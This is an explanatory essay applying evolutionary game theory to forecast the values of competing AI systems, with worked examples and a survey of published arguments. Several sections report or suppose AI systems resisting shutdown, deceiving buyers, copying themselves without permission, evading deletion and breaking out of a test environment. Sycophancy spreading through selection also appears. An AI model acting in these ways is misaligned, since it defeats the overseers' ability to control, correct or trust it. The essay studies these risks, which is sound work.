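# Can evolutionary stability predict the values of competing AI systems?

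## What evolutionary stability means and how it is used to predict AI values

An evolutionarily stable strategy is a way of behaving that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone in a population uses it. The biologist John Maynard Smith and the geneticist George Price introduced the idea in a 1973 paper on why animals of the same species so rarely fight to the death. They showed that restraint can benefit the individual animal, because the success of any way of fighting depends on how the other animals fight. Earlier explanations had usually relied on the harm that all-out war would do to the species.

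Economists and philosophers have since applied the idea to human customs, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use it to forecast what future AI systems will value. AI systems compete for users, money and computing power, and some dispositions (stable tendencies in behaviour, such as honesty or flattery) help them compete. Working out which dispositions would survive seems to give a forecast that does not depend on what developers intend. This reasoning has produced both a hopeful forecast and a catastrophic one, which share most of their premises.

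### The definition and the equation

Fitness, in this setting, is the rate at which a type spreads or persists relative to its rivals. Write E(I, J) for the payoff, in units of fitness, to a player who uses strategy I against an opponent who uses J. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, restated the 1973 definition. Strategy I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

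- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

While J is rare, nearly every opponent plays I, so the first line usually determines which strategy does better. The second line applies when J does exactly as well against I as I does. Any difference then comes from the few encounters with J players, so I has to do better than J in those.

An evolutionarily stable strategy is closely related to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not evolutionarily stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives an example in which two players who both choose A receive 2 each, and any other pairing gives both players 1. A population that plays B is in Nash equilibrium, since a lone player who switches to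 A still gets 1. But when two A players meet, they each get 2, so A spreads. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy. In others the stable outcome is a mixture, with aggressive and peaceable animals living side by side in fixed proportions.

The definition describes a resting place and leaves out how a population gets there. For that, theorists most often use the replicator equation:

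dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's current fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. A strategy's share grows in proportion to its current size and to how far its fitness exceeds the average. The same equation applies without births or genes if players occasionally compare their payoff with that of a randomly chosen player and switch to that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap. This is why people think they can apply it to companies that imitate each other's products. A theorem in the appendix to *Why multilingual, and how to keep it*, a paper on the survival of languages, shows that under this equation a population close to an evolutionarily stable strategy moves back to it.

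Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, point out that the equation treats the game as the only source of differences in fitness. Its predictions can be wrong if two types in a population of limited size also grow at different speeds for reasons outside the game. Cooperators that grow faster for such reasons can survive alongside defectors that the equation predicts will eliminate them. An AI lineage, meaning a line of systems each derived from the one before, could likewise spread because it is cheap to run, however it treats other systems.

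### Tit-for-tat against constant defection

In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example, each of two players can help the other. Helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other player 3. In a single round, a player scores higher by refusing to help, whatever the other player does. Suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, with a 90 per cent chance after each round that another will follow, so they play ten rounds on average. A tit-for-tat player helps in the first round and afterwards copies the opponent's last move. A constant defector never helps.

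| Payoff to the row player | against tit-for-tat | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | −1 |
| Defector | 3 | 0 |

Two tit-for-tat players each gain 3 and lose 1 in every round, for a net gain of 20 each over ten rounds. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, it loses 1 in the first round and then stops helping, so the defector gains 3 only once. Two defectors gain nothing.

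Tit-for-tat and defection both pass Maynard Smith's first test, because each earns more against itself than the other earns against it (20 versus 3 for tit-for-tat, and 0 versus −1 for defection). In a large population where 99 per cent play tit-for-tat, a tit-for-tat player earns 19.79 on average and a defector earns 2.97. Where 99 per cent defect, a tit-for-tat player earns −0.79 and a defector earns 0.03. The rare type's share shrinks in both cases. If x is the share of tit-for-tat players, the replicator equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(18x − 1), so tit-for-tat grows if it starts above one eighteenth of the population, about 5.6 per cent, and dies out if it starts below.

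That result holds only when there are two strategies. If we add players who always help, as in the three-strategy version discussed in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tit-for-tat is, strictly speaking, no longer evolutionarily stable. Unconditional helpers and tit-for-tat players earn 20 in every pairing with one another, so tit-for-tat meets neither condition in the definition. The helpers' share can then rise by chance (drift), and a defector earns 3 per round against a helper, or 30 in all. Nobody has a complete list of the strategies AI systems could use, so a stability result for them could fail in the same way.

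### The hopeful prediction

In December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a detailed version of the hopeful argument in a talk at a San Diego workshop on the world after human-level AI. He was responding to the familiar fear that if very many AI systems compete hard, anything that does not help them win, including any concern for people, will disappear.

Millidge first looks at environments where competition is already as fierce as it can be. Plankton have competed in a nearly uniform ocean for a very long time, and they have evolved into an enormous variety of species, not the single winner that people who fear competition would predict. He attributes this variety to diminishing returns, limited energy budgets that force organisms to specialise, and selection pressure on other species to evolve against any species that becomes common.

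Millidge then argues that competition rewards cooperation, because a group whose members help each other beats the same number of individuals who fight among themselves. Such a group has to deal with cheats, however, and he thinks many human emotions evolved to help with this. In his account, affection holds partnerships together, and anger drives people to punish those who break them.

Cooperation gives rise to values because agents have limited computing power. An agent that could work out every consequence of every act would calculate, case by case, whether to keep its word. Real agents cannot do this, so they compress the lessons of many encounters into general rules, such as the rule against stealing. People teach these rules to newcomers and, over generations, refine them into ideas like justice and duty. Because the pressures behind the rules are general, Millidge expects that a society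 of AI systems might arrive at something similar. Language models also have a head start, since they learn from human writing, which is full of these ideas.

The argument is explicitly conditional. Millidge's conditions are these:

- Many agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- Most dealings leave both sides better off.
- Agents can cheat, and others can catch and deter them.
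- Agents meet repeatedly, remember one another and have reputations to lose.
- They can communicate well enough to make agreements.
- None of them can afford to calculate the best move every time.

He acknowledges that advanced AI might break most of them. One system might become far stronger than the rest. If systems can read each other's internal states, deception might become impossible, and values that exist to guard against it would no longer be needed. Agents might merge instead of trading. With enough computing power, they might never need rules at all, and would still cooperate without anything a moral philosopher would call a value.

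### The pessimistic prediction

In his 2023 paper "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks makes the pessimistic case. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that customers do not want.

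Hendrycks then asks which variants would spread. Suppose one business agent is told never to break the law and another is told not to get caught breaking it. The second has all the first agent's options and a few more, so it earns more on average. A system that its owner finds awkward to switch off outlasts an easier one. A system that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. Companies and armies that refuse to hand decisions to such systems fall behind those that agree. On his account, the result is a population of selfish AIs, where "selfish" means behaving in ways that spread a system's own kind at others' expense, regardless of intent.

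Hendrycks and Millidge disagree less about cooperation than their conclusions suggest. Hendrycks accepts that AI systems may well cooperate with each other, but he argues that humans will soon have little to offer them, and reciprocity needs two sides with something to give. Suppose the tit-for-tat game has ten expected rounds and a cost of 1, as before, but the value of a human's help to an AI system falls from 3. Below about 1.11, the system gains more by taking the help once and giving nothing back than by ten rounds of fair exchange. Cooperation between humans and advanced AI then depends on Millidge's first condition, that power stays roughly equal, which is the condition most in doubt in their case.

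*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply to Hendrycks, rejects his starting point because the people who select AI systems have foresight and may prefer docile, obedient ones even in a ruthless market. It accepts that his conclusion would hold if AIs ever reproduced on their own without human supervision. By contrast, *The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (2025) uses a mathematical framework to conclude that "personality engineering" fails under selection pressure, which would leave developers little influence over AI values.

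In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) prove a theorem that formalizes a version of this worry. In their model, every firm runs one machine, made up of hardware and the software that controls it. The firm decides how much electricity the machine gets. The software uses the first h units of output to make new machines with the same software, and the rest to make goods for people. In equilibrium, each machine must replace itself exactly once, so efficient software has h equal to 1. Software with h equal to 1.1 makes more copies of itself and leaves less for people.

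The outcome depends on what buyers can see. If they can read the software perfectly, the market can set the price of every over-reproducing machine at zero. No firm then has a reason to give such a machine enough power to outgrow the rest, and the efficient outcome can be stable. If buyers can see nothing, all machines get the same electricity, the over-reproducing ones multiply, and in the only stable equilibrium machines make nothing but machines and human consumption is zero. Ely and Szentes prove that this is still the only stable equilibrium when buyers see a count of the machines that each seller's machine has produced, if the count contains any noise, however small.

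Small cheats are very hard to catch. Suppose the count can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction and errors near the limit are rare (a triangular distribution). Software that makes 1.01 copies of itself then produces a suspicious count only 0.5 per cent of the time. Even if buyers destroy every copy whenever that happens, the software leaves 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, copies per round, so it spreads. If the count were ten times more accurate, software that makes 1.0001 copies would still get ahead, though its guaranteed lead would be a hundred times smaller.

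The theorem is strong, but it assumes that errors near the limit are rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the same cheat would be detected 5 per cent of the time and could be left with only 0.96 copies per round, and the proof would no longer work. The model also leaves out regulators and developers who revise the software. On the other hand, Ely and Szentes let humans keep control of the electricity, which they regard as a best case for humans. Their machines never compete with people directly, and the disaster comes from ordinary firms maximising profit.

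### Stable, reached and valued

Both forecasts tend to conflate three claims, though evidence for one is not evidence for the next: that a behaviour is stable, that selection will lead to it, and that AI systems will value it for its own sake.

Ely and Szentes establish only the first kind of claim. Their theorem identifies which market outcome would resist small invasions, but not when the efficient outcome would collapse. In the illustration above, the greedy software's guaranteed lead over its rivals shrinks to one part in twenty thousand per round once monitoring becomes sharp.

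Stability also doesn't determine which of several outcomes a population reaches. Maynard Smith recognized from the start that a game may have more than one stable strategy, and that a population will evolve to one or another "according to its initial composition". He also reported a computer simulation of a three-strategy game that cycled and never settled. In the tit-for-tat game, the fact that cooperation is stable doesn't show that a population in which only 2 per cent cooperate will become cooperative.

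Showing that AI systems would value cooperation for its own sake is harder still, because selection acts on what agents do. Compare an agent that keeps promises because it cares about keeping them with one that checks each time whether keeping the promise benefits it. As long as the two act alike, they get the same payoff and competition cannot separate them. But suppose the players know that their game will last exactly ten rounds. Against a tit-for-tat player, the calculating agent cooperates nine times and defects in the last round, scoring 21 points, while the sincere agent scores 20. If the calculation uses up less than 1 point, selection favours the calculating agent. If it uses up more, the simple rule of always cooperating wins, which is Millidge's point about limited computation. But an AI system that followed this rule only to save effort might drop it once cooperation stopped being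 useful.

The pessimistic forecast has an advantage because it needs fewer of the three claims. An AI system that deceives people does damage whatever its motives, so Hendrycks only needs to predict behaviour. The same is true of a forecast that AI systems will treat people well while doing so benefits them. The forecast that they will come to share something like human values, and keep treating people well when it no longer benefits them, needs all three claims.

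### What both predictions take for granted

The replicator equation describes types that pass on their traits. It applies to AI systems only if they do the same, faithfully enough that a successful disposition in one model appears in its successors. Whether this process counts as Darwinian is disputed. In May 2026, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) assessed a new paper on the question by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), they argue that an era of "evolvable AI" is beginning.

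Both forecasts also need enough generations, meaning rounds in which successors replace or outgrow their predecessors. The models measure time in generations rather than months, so the competition could end before reaching a stable outcome. Both forecasts also need many competitors, because the averages in the tit-for-tat example hold for a large population. When only a handful of developers compete, one company's bad year can remove a disposition that was doing well.

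The forecast also assumes that the rewards don't change. Tit-for-tat is stable at ten expected rounds but not below 1.5, so a change in how often AI systems deal with the same partners could reverse the forecast. Finally, the competition has to continue. If one system came to dominate the others, selection between them would stop, and the values that mattered from then on would be the ones that system happened to have when it won.

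## Decide what is being copied and who does the selecting

To predict AI values from competition mathematically, a forecaster has to specify a population, a trait that its members pass on, and what makes some members spread faster than others. Hendrycks and Millidge both write mostly about "AIs" or "agents", which could mean model weights, product lines or the companies that sell them. These pass on traits with very different accuracy, and different people choose between them, so a forecast that holds for one can fail for another.

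### Four things that might evolve

Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's three conditions, which are variation, inheritance and differential success. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out that these conditions leave open where the variation comes from and who or what does the selecting, so dog breeding meets them just as evolution in the wild does. Four things in the AI industry might meet them too.

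A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set in training and determine how the model behaves. Computers copy them almost perfectly, but identical copies have no differences for selection to act on. Variation appears when people alter the copies, either through extra training (fine-tuning) or by merging several models into one. Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) describes merging several image generators and adapting them only for Japanese prompts. The merged model improved in Japanese and kept the strong English of its parents, so it did inherit traits, but people had chosen the direction of change. Developers usually start a major new model from fresh weights, so a lineage of weights tends to end at the next big training run.

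The training recipe survives that break. It includes the data, the code, the scoring rules that reward some answers over others, and any written description of how the model should behave. Developers keep the parts that worked, deliberately rewrite others, and copy from rivals, so a disposition can outlast the company that developed it. Boudry and Friederich point out that as innovations pass between lineages, the family tree becomes tangled and natural selection explains less.

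A persona, meaning a recognisable manner of talking, might spread through text alone. People post a chatbot's answers online, other developers collect the posts as training data, and later models pick up the manner. The blogger bturtel, in *Darwin's LLMs*, raises the possibility that AI systems could pass traits to one another. Experiments on subliminal learning support this in a narrow setting. A model trained on another model's output, even lists of numbers, can take on that model's preferences, mainly when both began from the same weights. How far a persona spreads depends on how often people repeat the text and how much of it developers filter out, so it could spread while the original chatbot loses customers.

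Firms also vary, and some grow while others fail, but inheritance between them is weak. AI companies rarely give rise to new ones, and employees who leave to found a company keep some of their old employer's habits and drop others.

### Separating selection from transmission

George Price, who wrote the 1973 paper with Maynard Smith, also found an equation that splits any change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to changes during copying. Suppose parent i has trait value zᵢ and leaves wᵢ successors, whose average trait value is zᵢ + dᵢ. Here dᵢ is how much the trait changes on the way from parent to successor. Write E for an average over all parents, z̄ for the parents' average trait and w̄ for their average number of successors. The average trait among the successors is then

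z̄′ = E[w(z + d)] / w̄

By the definition of covariance, E[wz] = Cov(w, z) + w̄z̄. Substituting this and subtracting z̄ gives the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[wd]/w̄

The covariance is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more successors. The average of wd measures how the trait changed during copying, with more weight on parents that left more successors.

Suppose four chatbots differ in how often they agree with a user's false statements. Over twelve months, the one that agrees least often disappears, the middle two have one successor each, and the one that agrees most often has two. Every developer also trains against this behavior and cuts its rate by 10 percentage points.

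| Chatbot | Flattery rate | Successors | Flattery rate of each successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | – |
| B | 20% | 1 | 10% |
| C | 30% | 1 | 20% |
| D | 40% | 2 | 30% |

The average started at 25 per cent. It would have risen to 32.5 per cent if successors had copied their parents exactly, so selection added 7.5 points. Retraining subtracted 10 points, leaving the average at 22.5 per cent. The market rewarded flattery, but developers' retraining reduced it by more, so the average alone would wrongly suggest that the market punishes flattery.

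The equation is an accounting identity that holds for any set of numbers, so it does not predict next year's. The split between selection and transmission also depends on which population is being measured. Suppose each developer had trained ten candidate successors and released the least flattering. The 10-point drop would count as transmission if the population is released chatbots, but as selection by the developer if it is all the candidates.

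### The objection that firms do not evolve

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, used a simple form of the Price equation to argue that limited resources and competing actors are not enough to produce evolution. Corporations compete, die and occasionally spin off others, but much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who cannot be copied. If a company's descendants barely resemble it after four generations, he reasoned, selection can never build up more than about four generations' worth of change.

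Yudkowsky compared this to the stars. Stars that explode early are missing from the night sky, so the ones we see tend to be long-lived, but they don't pass their longevity on to new stars. Similarly, bankruptcy removes bad companies without making the next ones better.

The total effect of selection depends heavily on how accurately successors copy their parents. Suppose selection shifts a trait by S in each round, and successors keep only a fraction h of whatever sets their parents apart from an ordinary company. The total shift then levels off at hS/(1 − h). If successors keep half, that limit is S, one round's worth of selection, however long the competition lasts. If they keep 90 per cent, it is 9S, and if they keep 99 per cent, it is 99S.

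The economist Edith Penrose raised a different objection to biological analogies in 1952. According to Levallois in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she argued that comparing firms to organisms leaves out the human intentions, such as the pursuit of profit, that explain a firm's behaviour. She also thought the comparison made a firm's growth look natural and even inevitable, which drew attention away from ethics and public policy. The same objection applies to AI, where the claim that "competition will select deceptive systems" can make decisions by particular executives, customers and officials look like a law of nature.

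Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter answered the inheritance problem in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. They proposed that firms' routines are inherited, meaning their settled ways of setting prices, hiring people or doing research. Routines can survive changes of staff, and they spread when a profitable firm expands or its rivals imitate it, so firms don't need to have offspring. In the Price equation, a firm's "successor" can be the same firm a year later, with w as its growth and d as the change in its routine. According to Levallois, Penrose later praised their work, although Nelson himself warned in 2007 against starting with biological theory and fitting economic facts to it.

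Nelson and Winter's theory fits AI developers better than it fits most companies, because so much of a training recipe exists as files that the next team can reuse exactly. Yudkowsky also argued that a company's complex features come mainly from human design, because whether it goes bankrupt conveys very little information. That argument still applies to AI developers.

That point limits some forecasts more than others. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined self-copying machines with a switch that stops them from multiplying. One error that breaks the switch could cause a disaster without any further adaptation. Similarly, AI systems could become somewhat more flattering through selection among variants that already exist. But competition could build something like human moral emotions only with many rounds of faithful copying or some other source of the complexity. For Millidge, that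 source is partly the human writing that models learn from.

### Breeding or an ecosystem

Even where all of Lewontin's conditions hold, the process may not resemble evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Populations differ in how accurately their members reproduce, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck. Most computer viruses, for example, reproduce well but hardly vary, which makes them a marginal case. Boudry and Friederich place AI development far from the standard case because engineers make large planned changes, companies borrow from each other and, above all, people with foresight do the selecting.

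Boudry and Friederich call this kind of selection "domestication". Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has regained that control. Breeders do not breed from dogs that attack people, and this strong selection has produced docile animals. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks begins with Lewontin's broad definition, which covers dog breeding, and then draws conclusions about selfishness that follow only from blind selection. They do not equate "domesticated" with "safe", since some people breed dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

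In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. An organism has to keep feeding and repairing itself, and natural selection has given it drives to do so. A language model does nothing to restore its electricity if the power fails. People select technologies for their usefulness, and training on human ratings automates that selection. Heylighen therefore expects AI systems to be submissive and sycophantic, and he worries more about chatbots that confirm users' delusions than about chatbots that seek power.

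His argument rules out less than he concludes. People who want an agent to finish long jobs will favour agents that get around obstacles, including interruptions. People also choose what seems useful to them, and sycophancy, his own example, spreads because what seems useful isn't always useful.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept much of this framework in their April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. According to their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, self-copying in open environments reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, an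 experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved without anyone designing them.

They see current research moving towards the ecosystem scenario and point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites coding agents and the system tests each new version. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. Both sides accept that Tierra was a contained experiment and that uncontrolled evolution of capable AI would be dangerous. They disagree about how well breeding will keep working.

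One of the three objections that Müller and his co-authors make to the comparison with domestic animals is about the trait being selected. Farmers selected for traits like milk or the size of corn stalks, which do not affect how easily they can control a cow or a cornfield. Developers select for cognitive ability, which may affect how easily they can control an AI system. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control, so ability does not bring a wish to escape. But a chess program can only play chess, and the objection is about what a capable system could do if it had a reason to. His example shows that skill at one task does not create a motive to escape, but not that a general agent stays equally easy to control as it improves.

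Another objection is that there is no single breeder. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can copy and alter them. Even if the developer selects for docility, platforms may select for engagement and criminals for hacking ability. Boudry replies that medieval farmers also bred crops without central direction, and that many breeders with different tastes make convergence on one selfish type less likely. This weakens the forecast of uniform selfishness, but it is less reassuring about escape, because one careless holder of the weights is enough to release a self-copying variant.

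The most difficult objection for Boudry comes from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), who argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people can test complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts the risk but notes that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either. Simple arithmetic supports his critics. If a model fails disastrously once in a million tasks, 100,000 tests will miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time, but the failure would occur about a hundred times over 100 million tasks after release.

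Boudry and Friederich grant that a selfish system that understood how people were selecting might hide its motives, but they think this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Selection based on appearances doesn't require that assumption. In Ely and Szentes's model, the software that over-reproduces has no motives, and it spreads because buyers cannot reliably tell it from honest software.

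Boudry also argues that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread does not depend on whether the deception works. That is true of a single conversation, but ratings and sales help determine what developers keep from one release to the next. He relies on this kind of selection when he says that companies retrain models that deceive and select against deception in later releases.

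### How the answer changes a forecast

Once forecasters have decided what is being copied, they can ask what would make it spread. The answer varies enough with what is copied that a single prediction about "AI values" usually covers several populations at once.

| What is copied | Who or what selects | What tends to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights | People who download and adapt models | Whatever suits their purposes, including fewer refusals |
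| Training recipe | Developers, guided by tests, sales and rules | Dispositions that look good on those measures and that rivals can copy |
| Persona in text | People who repost answers, developers who filter data | A memorable manner |
| Firm habits | Customers, investors and regulators | Habits that help a firm grow, if they survive changes of staff |
| Agents that copy themselves | Available computing power and attempts at deletion | Fast copying and evasion |

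Whether selection favors resistance to being switched off depends on who does the selecting. If owners notice the trait and discard the systems that have it, it covaries negatively with the number of successors. Among agents that copy themselves without permission, the covariance is positive, because those that are easy to switch off get removed. Hendrycks's conclusion fits the last row of the table much better than the others. Applying it to today's chatbots requires showing that buyers and developers cannot see the trait or do not mind it.

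Imperfect deletion can make things worse. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, compares it to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria, in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, its announcement of the PNAS paper. Suppose each unauthorised copy makes 20 new copies a week and then stops, and defenders delete 99 per cent of them. Each copy then leaves 0.2 survivors on average, so the population dies out. A variant that gets past the defenders 6 per cent of the time leaves 1.2, so its population grows.

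The PNAS paper concludes that human control over copying has to be complete. The example suggests a slightly weaker requirement, that defenders keep every variant that could arise below 5 per cent. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning for good. Decades of experience with computer viruses support him, although virus writers mostly had to make each improvement themselves.

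### Signs that control over copying is passing to AI systems

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn the distinction between breeding and ecosystems into something an auditor could check. They would ask whether a deployed system has these properties:

- It can start new instances of itself without a person's approval.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later instances.
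- Something makes the instances vary, such as self-modification, fine-tuning or merging.
- Rewards, market performance or the ability to avoid deletion affect which instances last.
- It can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services or other tools.

The five properties matter most in combination. An ordinary chatbot already faces selection through sales, and many agents have memories and access to tools. A system with all five could become a lineage without anyone deciding that it should. Rana and Singh would require developers to record the descent of prompts, memories and model variants, and would prohibit agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision.

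Some of the properties have already appeared. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or exploited security holes to make unauthorised copies. They accept that this is not yet a product of evolution. Readers commenting on Boudry's later essay described an incident in which agents running OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They said the agents used a series of short-lived environments to avoid detection. This is evidence that the agents could gain access and evade detection, but not of inheritance, because the account does not include altered copies that survived and left descendants.

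Stronger evidence would be unauthorised copies that pay for their own computing power, or changes that one instance makes to itself appearing in later instances that no person launched. The clearest sign would be if the copies that survived each attempt at removal were harder to delete than those before, and their descendants were too. Deletion would then be selecting among them as antibiotics select among bacteria.

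## Estimate how many generations selection needs

Competition has time to reach its predicted outcome only if the forecast period includes at least as many generations as selection needs.

### The log-odds rule

Take two types of AI system that differ in one disposition. Write x for the share of the first type and s for the selection strength, which is the difference between the two types' logarithmic growth rates per generation. With only two types, the replicator equation reduces to

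dx/dt = s x(1 − x)

A favoured type spreads slowly while it is rare, because it has few copies to multiply, and slowly again once it is common, because few rivals remain to replace. Dividing both sides by x(1 − x) turns the left side into the rate of change of ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. If s stays constant, then after t generations

ln(xₜ/(1 − xₜ)) = ln(x₀/(1 − x₀)) + st

The log-odds therefore rise by s each generation. A share of 1 per cent means odds of 1 to 99, or log-odds of −4.6, and a share of 99 per cent means log-odds of +4.6. Rising from 1 to 99 per cent therefore takes about 9.2/s generations. If s is 0.05, an advantage of about 5 per cent per generation, this takes about 184 generations. If s is 0.7, the favoured type doubles relative to its rival every generation, and the rise takes about 13 generations.

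The rule still works when the environment varies at random. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, simulated a population in which one individual in 10,000 already behaved in a way that suited the new conditions, with an average growth advantage of 0.081. The rule gives about 141 generations for this type to reach 90 per cent of the population, by which point the population has recovered nearly all its lost growth. In the simulations, selection alone took about 145 generations, compared with 22 when individuals could also learn and pass on what they had learned.

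Biologists use the same rule to measure selection. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) compares several ways of calculating fitness from competitions between microbes and recommends the change in log-odds for most cases. A common alternative, the change in the logarithm of the share, overstates how much a type's share will grow once the type is common.

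Market forecasts can go wrong in the same way. Suppose chatbots with some disposition go from 10 to 20 per cent of a market in a year. The log-odds rule predicts shares of 36, 56 and 74 per cent over the next three years, whereas repeated doubling would give 40, 80 and an impossible 160. If a generation lasts four months, s is 0.27, and going from 20 to 99 per cent would take another 22 generations, or a little over seven years.

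### How many generations fit into three years

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a companion paper on whether selection would favour AI systems that help people, Lo and Zhao (2026) count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation, lasting three months to a year. At one major release every four months, which is within that range, there would be nine generations in three years. The table shows how strong selection would have to be for a disposition to go from 1 to 99 per cent in that time.

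| Length of a generation | Generations in three years | s needed | Growth relative to the rival, per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3 | 3.06 | 21 times |
| Four months | 9 | 1.02 | 2.8 times |
| One week | 156 | 0.059 | 1.06 times |
| One day | 1,095 | 0.0084 | 1.008 times |

A takeover needs an advantage of only 6 per cent with weekly rounds or 0.8 per cent with daily rounds, but shortening the generation does not speed it up if s shrinks in proportion. If customers switch so slowly that one chatbot doubles relative to its rival only once a year, s is 0.23 per four-month release, 0.013 per week or 0.0019 per day, and the takeover takes about 13 years in every case. Frequent updates bring more selection only if developers choose among variants in each round, for example by trying several versions on users every day and keeping the best.

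The rounds also differ in what they can change. Developers usually start a major new model from fresh weights, so they can alter almost anything in it, including its abilities and its most general reasoning habits. In a weekly update they would more likely fine-tune the existing model, which can make it more flattering, more cautious or more talkative but leaves most of what it learned in place. Agent software is the program around a model that holds its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. Developers can rewrite it daily, changing how long an agent persists with a task, how often it asks for approval and how freely it spends money.

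Fast rounds also reward only what people can measure quickly. In a day, people can see whether users liked an answer or an agent finished its task, but not whether the agent's advice was sound or whether it kept a promise over six months. Daily selection can therefore favour persistence or flattery far more easily than reliability. Agent software is also built around a particular model, so some of what a year of daily selection produces may disappear when developers rewrite the instructions for the next model.

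### A model in which selection takes centuries

In Lo and Zhao's coevolution model, each lineage of AI systems divides its copies between two activities. Some copies provide a service to people, which uses up a fraction c of the resources those copies could have used to multiply. The others only multiply, and in most generations they multiply faster. But in each generation, with probability p, a shared failure, such as a fault in the lineage's common infrastructure, strikes every copy at once. People then restore copies, preferring those that have helped them.

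A lineage whose copies never help grows fastest in good times but may not survive the first failure, while one whose copies always help gives up some growth in every generation. Selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithmic growth, which often lies in between. In the simplest version, people always recognise the helpful copies, offer no rewards in normal times and are the only ones who can restore anything. If p is the chance of failure and c is the fraction of growth lost by helping, the best share of helpful copies is p/c, or 1 if p/c is greater than 1. With a 5 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent loss of growth, half of the favoured lineage's copies help.

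Lo and Zhao prove a lower bound on how long this lineage needs to catch up with a rival. If it starts at z₀ times the rival's size, where z₀ is less than 1, the expected number of generations is at least

log(1/z₀) / (difference in growth rates)

This is the log-odds rule again, since the logarithm of the size ratio must rise from log z₀ to zero. It is only a lower bound because growth comes in random jumps, so the favoured lineage usually jumps past equal size instead of landing exactly on it.

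Under their formula for growth rates, selection can be slow. With the 5 and 10 per cent figures, the lineage with half its copies helping outgrows one with three quarters helping by only 0.0051 per generation. If it starts at a hundredth of the rival's size, it needs at least 910 generations on average to catch up, or about 300 years at four months per generation. Against a lineage whose copies all help, its advantage is 0.0167 per generation, and the minimum falls to 276 generations, or 92 years.

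Lo and Zhao also simulated what would happen after people gave up control. They started with 101 lineages, ranging from never helping to always helping. For 40 generations, people penalised copies that only multiplied and rewarded those that helped, and then they stopped doing both. In the three settings they tried, selection would eventually bring the average share of helpful activity down to 0.48, 0.20 or 0.38. Yet over the first 50 generations it averaged at least 0.87. The median time to come within 0.05 of the long-run value was between 600 and 2,200 generations, which is at least 150 to 550 years by their estimate of a generation's length.

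In the model, people watching the first fifty generations would have good reason to think the systems had stayed helpful, but they would be wrong about the end state. In the case that ends at 0.20, the share falls below the one third that, on Lo and Zhao's assumptions, humans need to avoid decline as AI systems multiply. The delay would also give people several human lifetimes to notice and respond.

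The numbers are illustrative. Lo and Zhao say the model's parameters are hard to estimate and its thresholds are not forecasts. The model also makes selection look faster by including every kind of lineage from the start, so the population never has to wait for the best one to appear.

### Takeovers and mixtures

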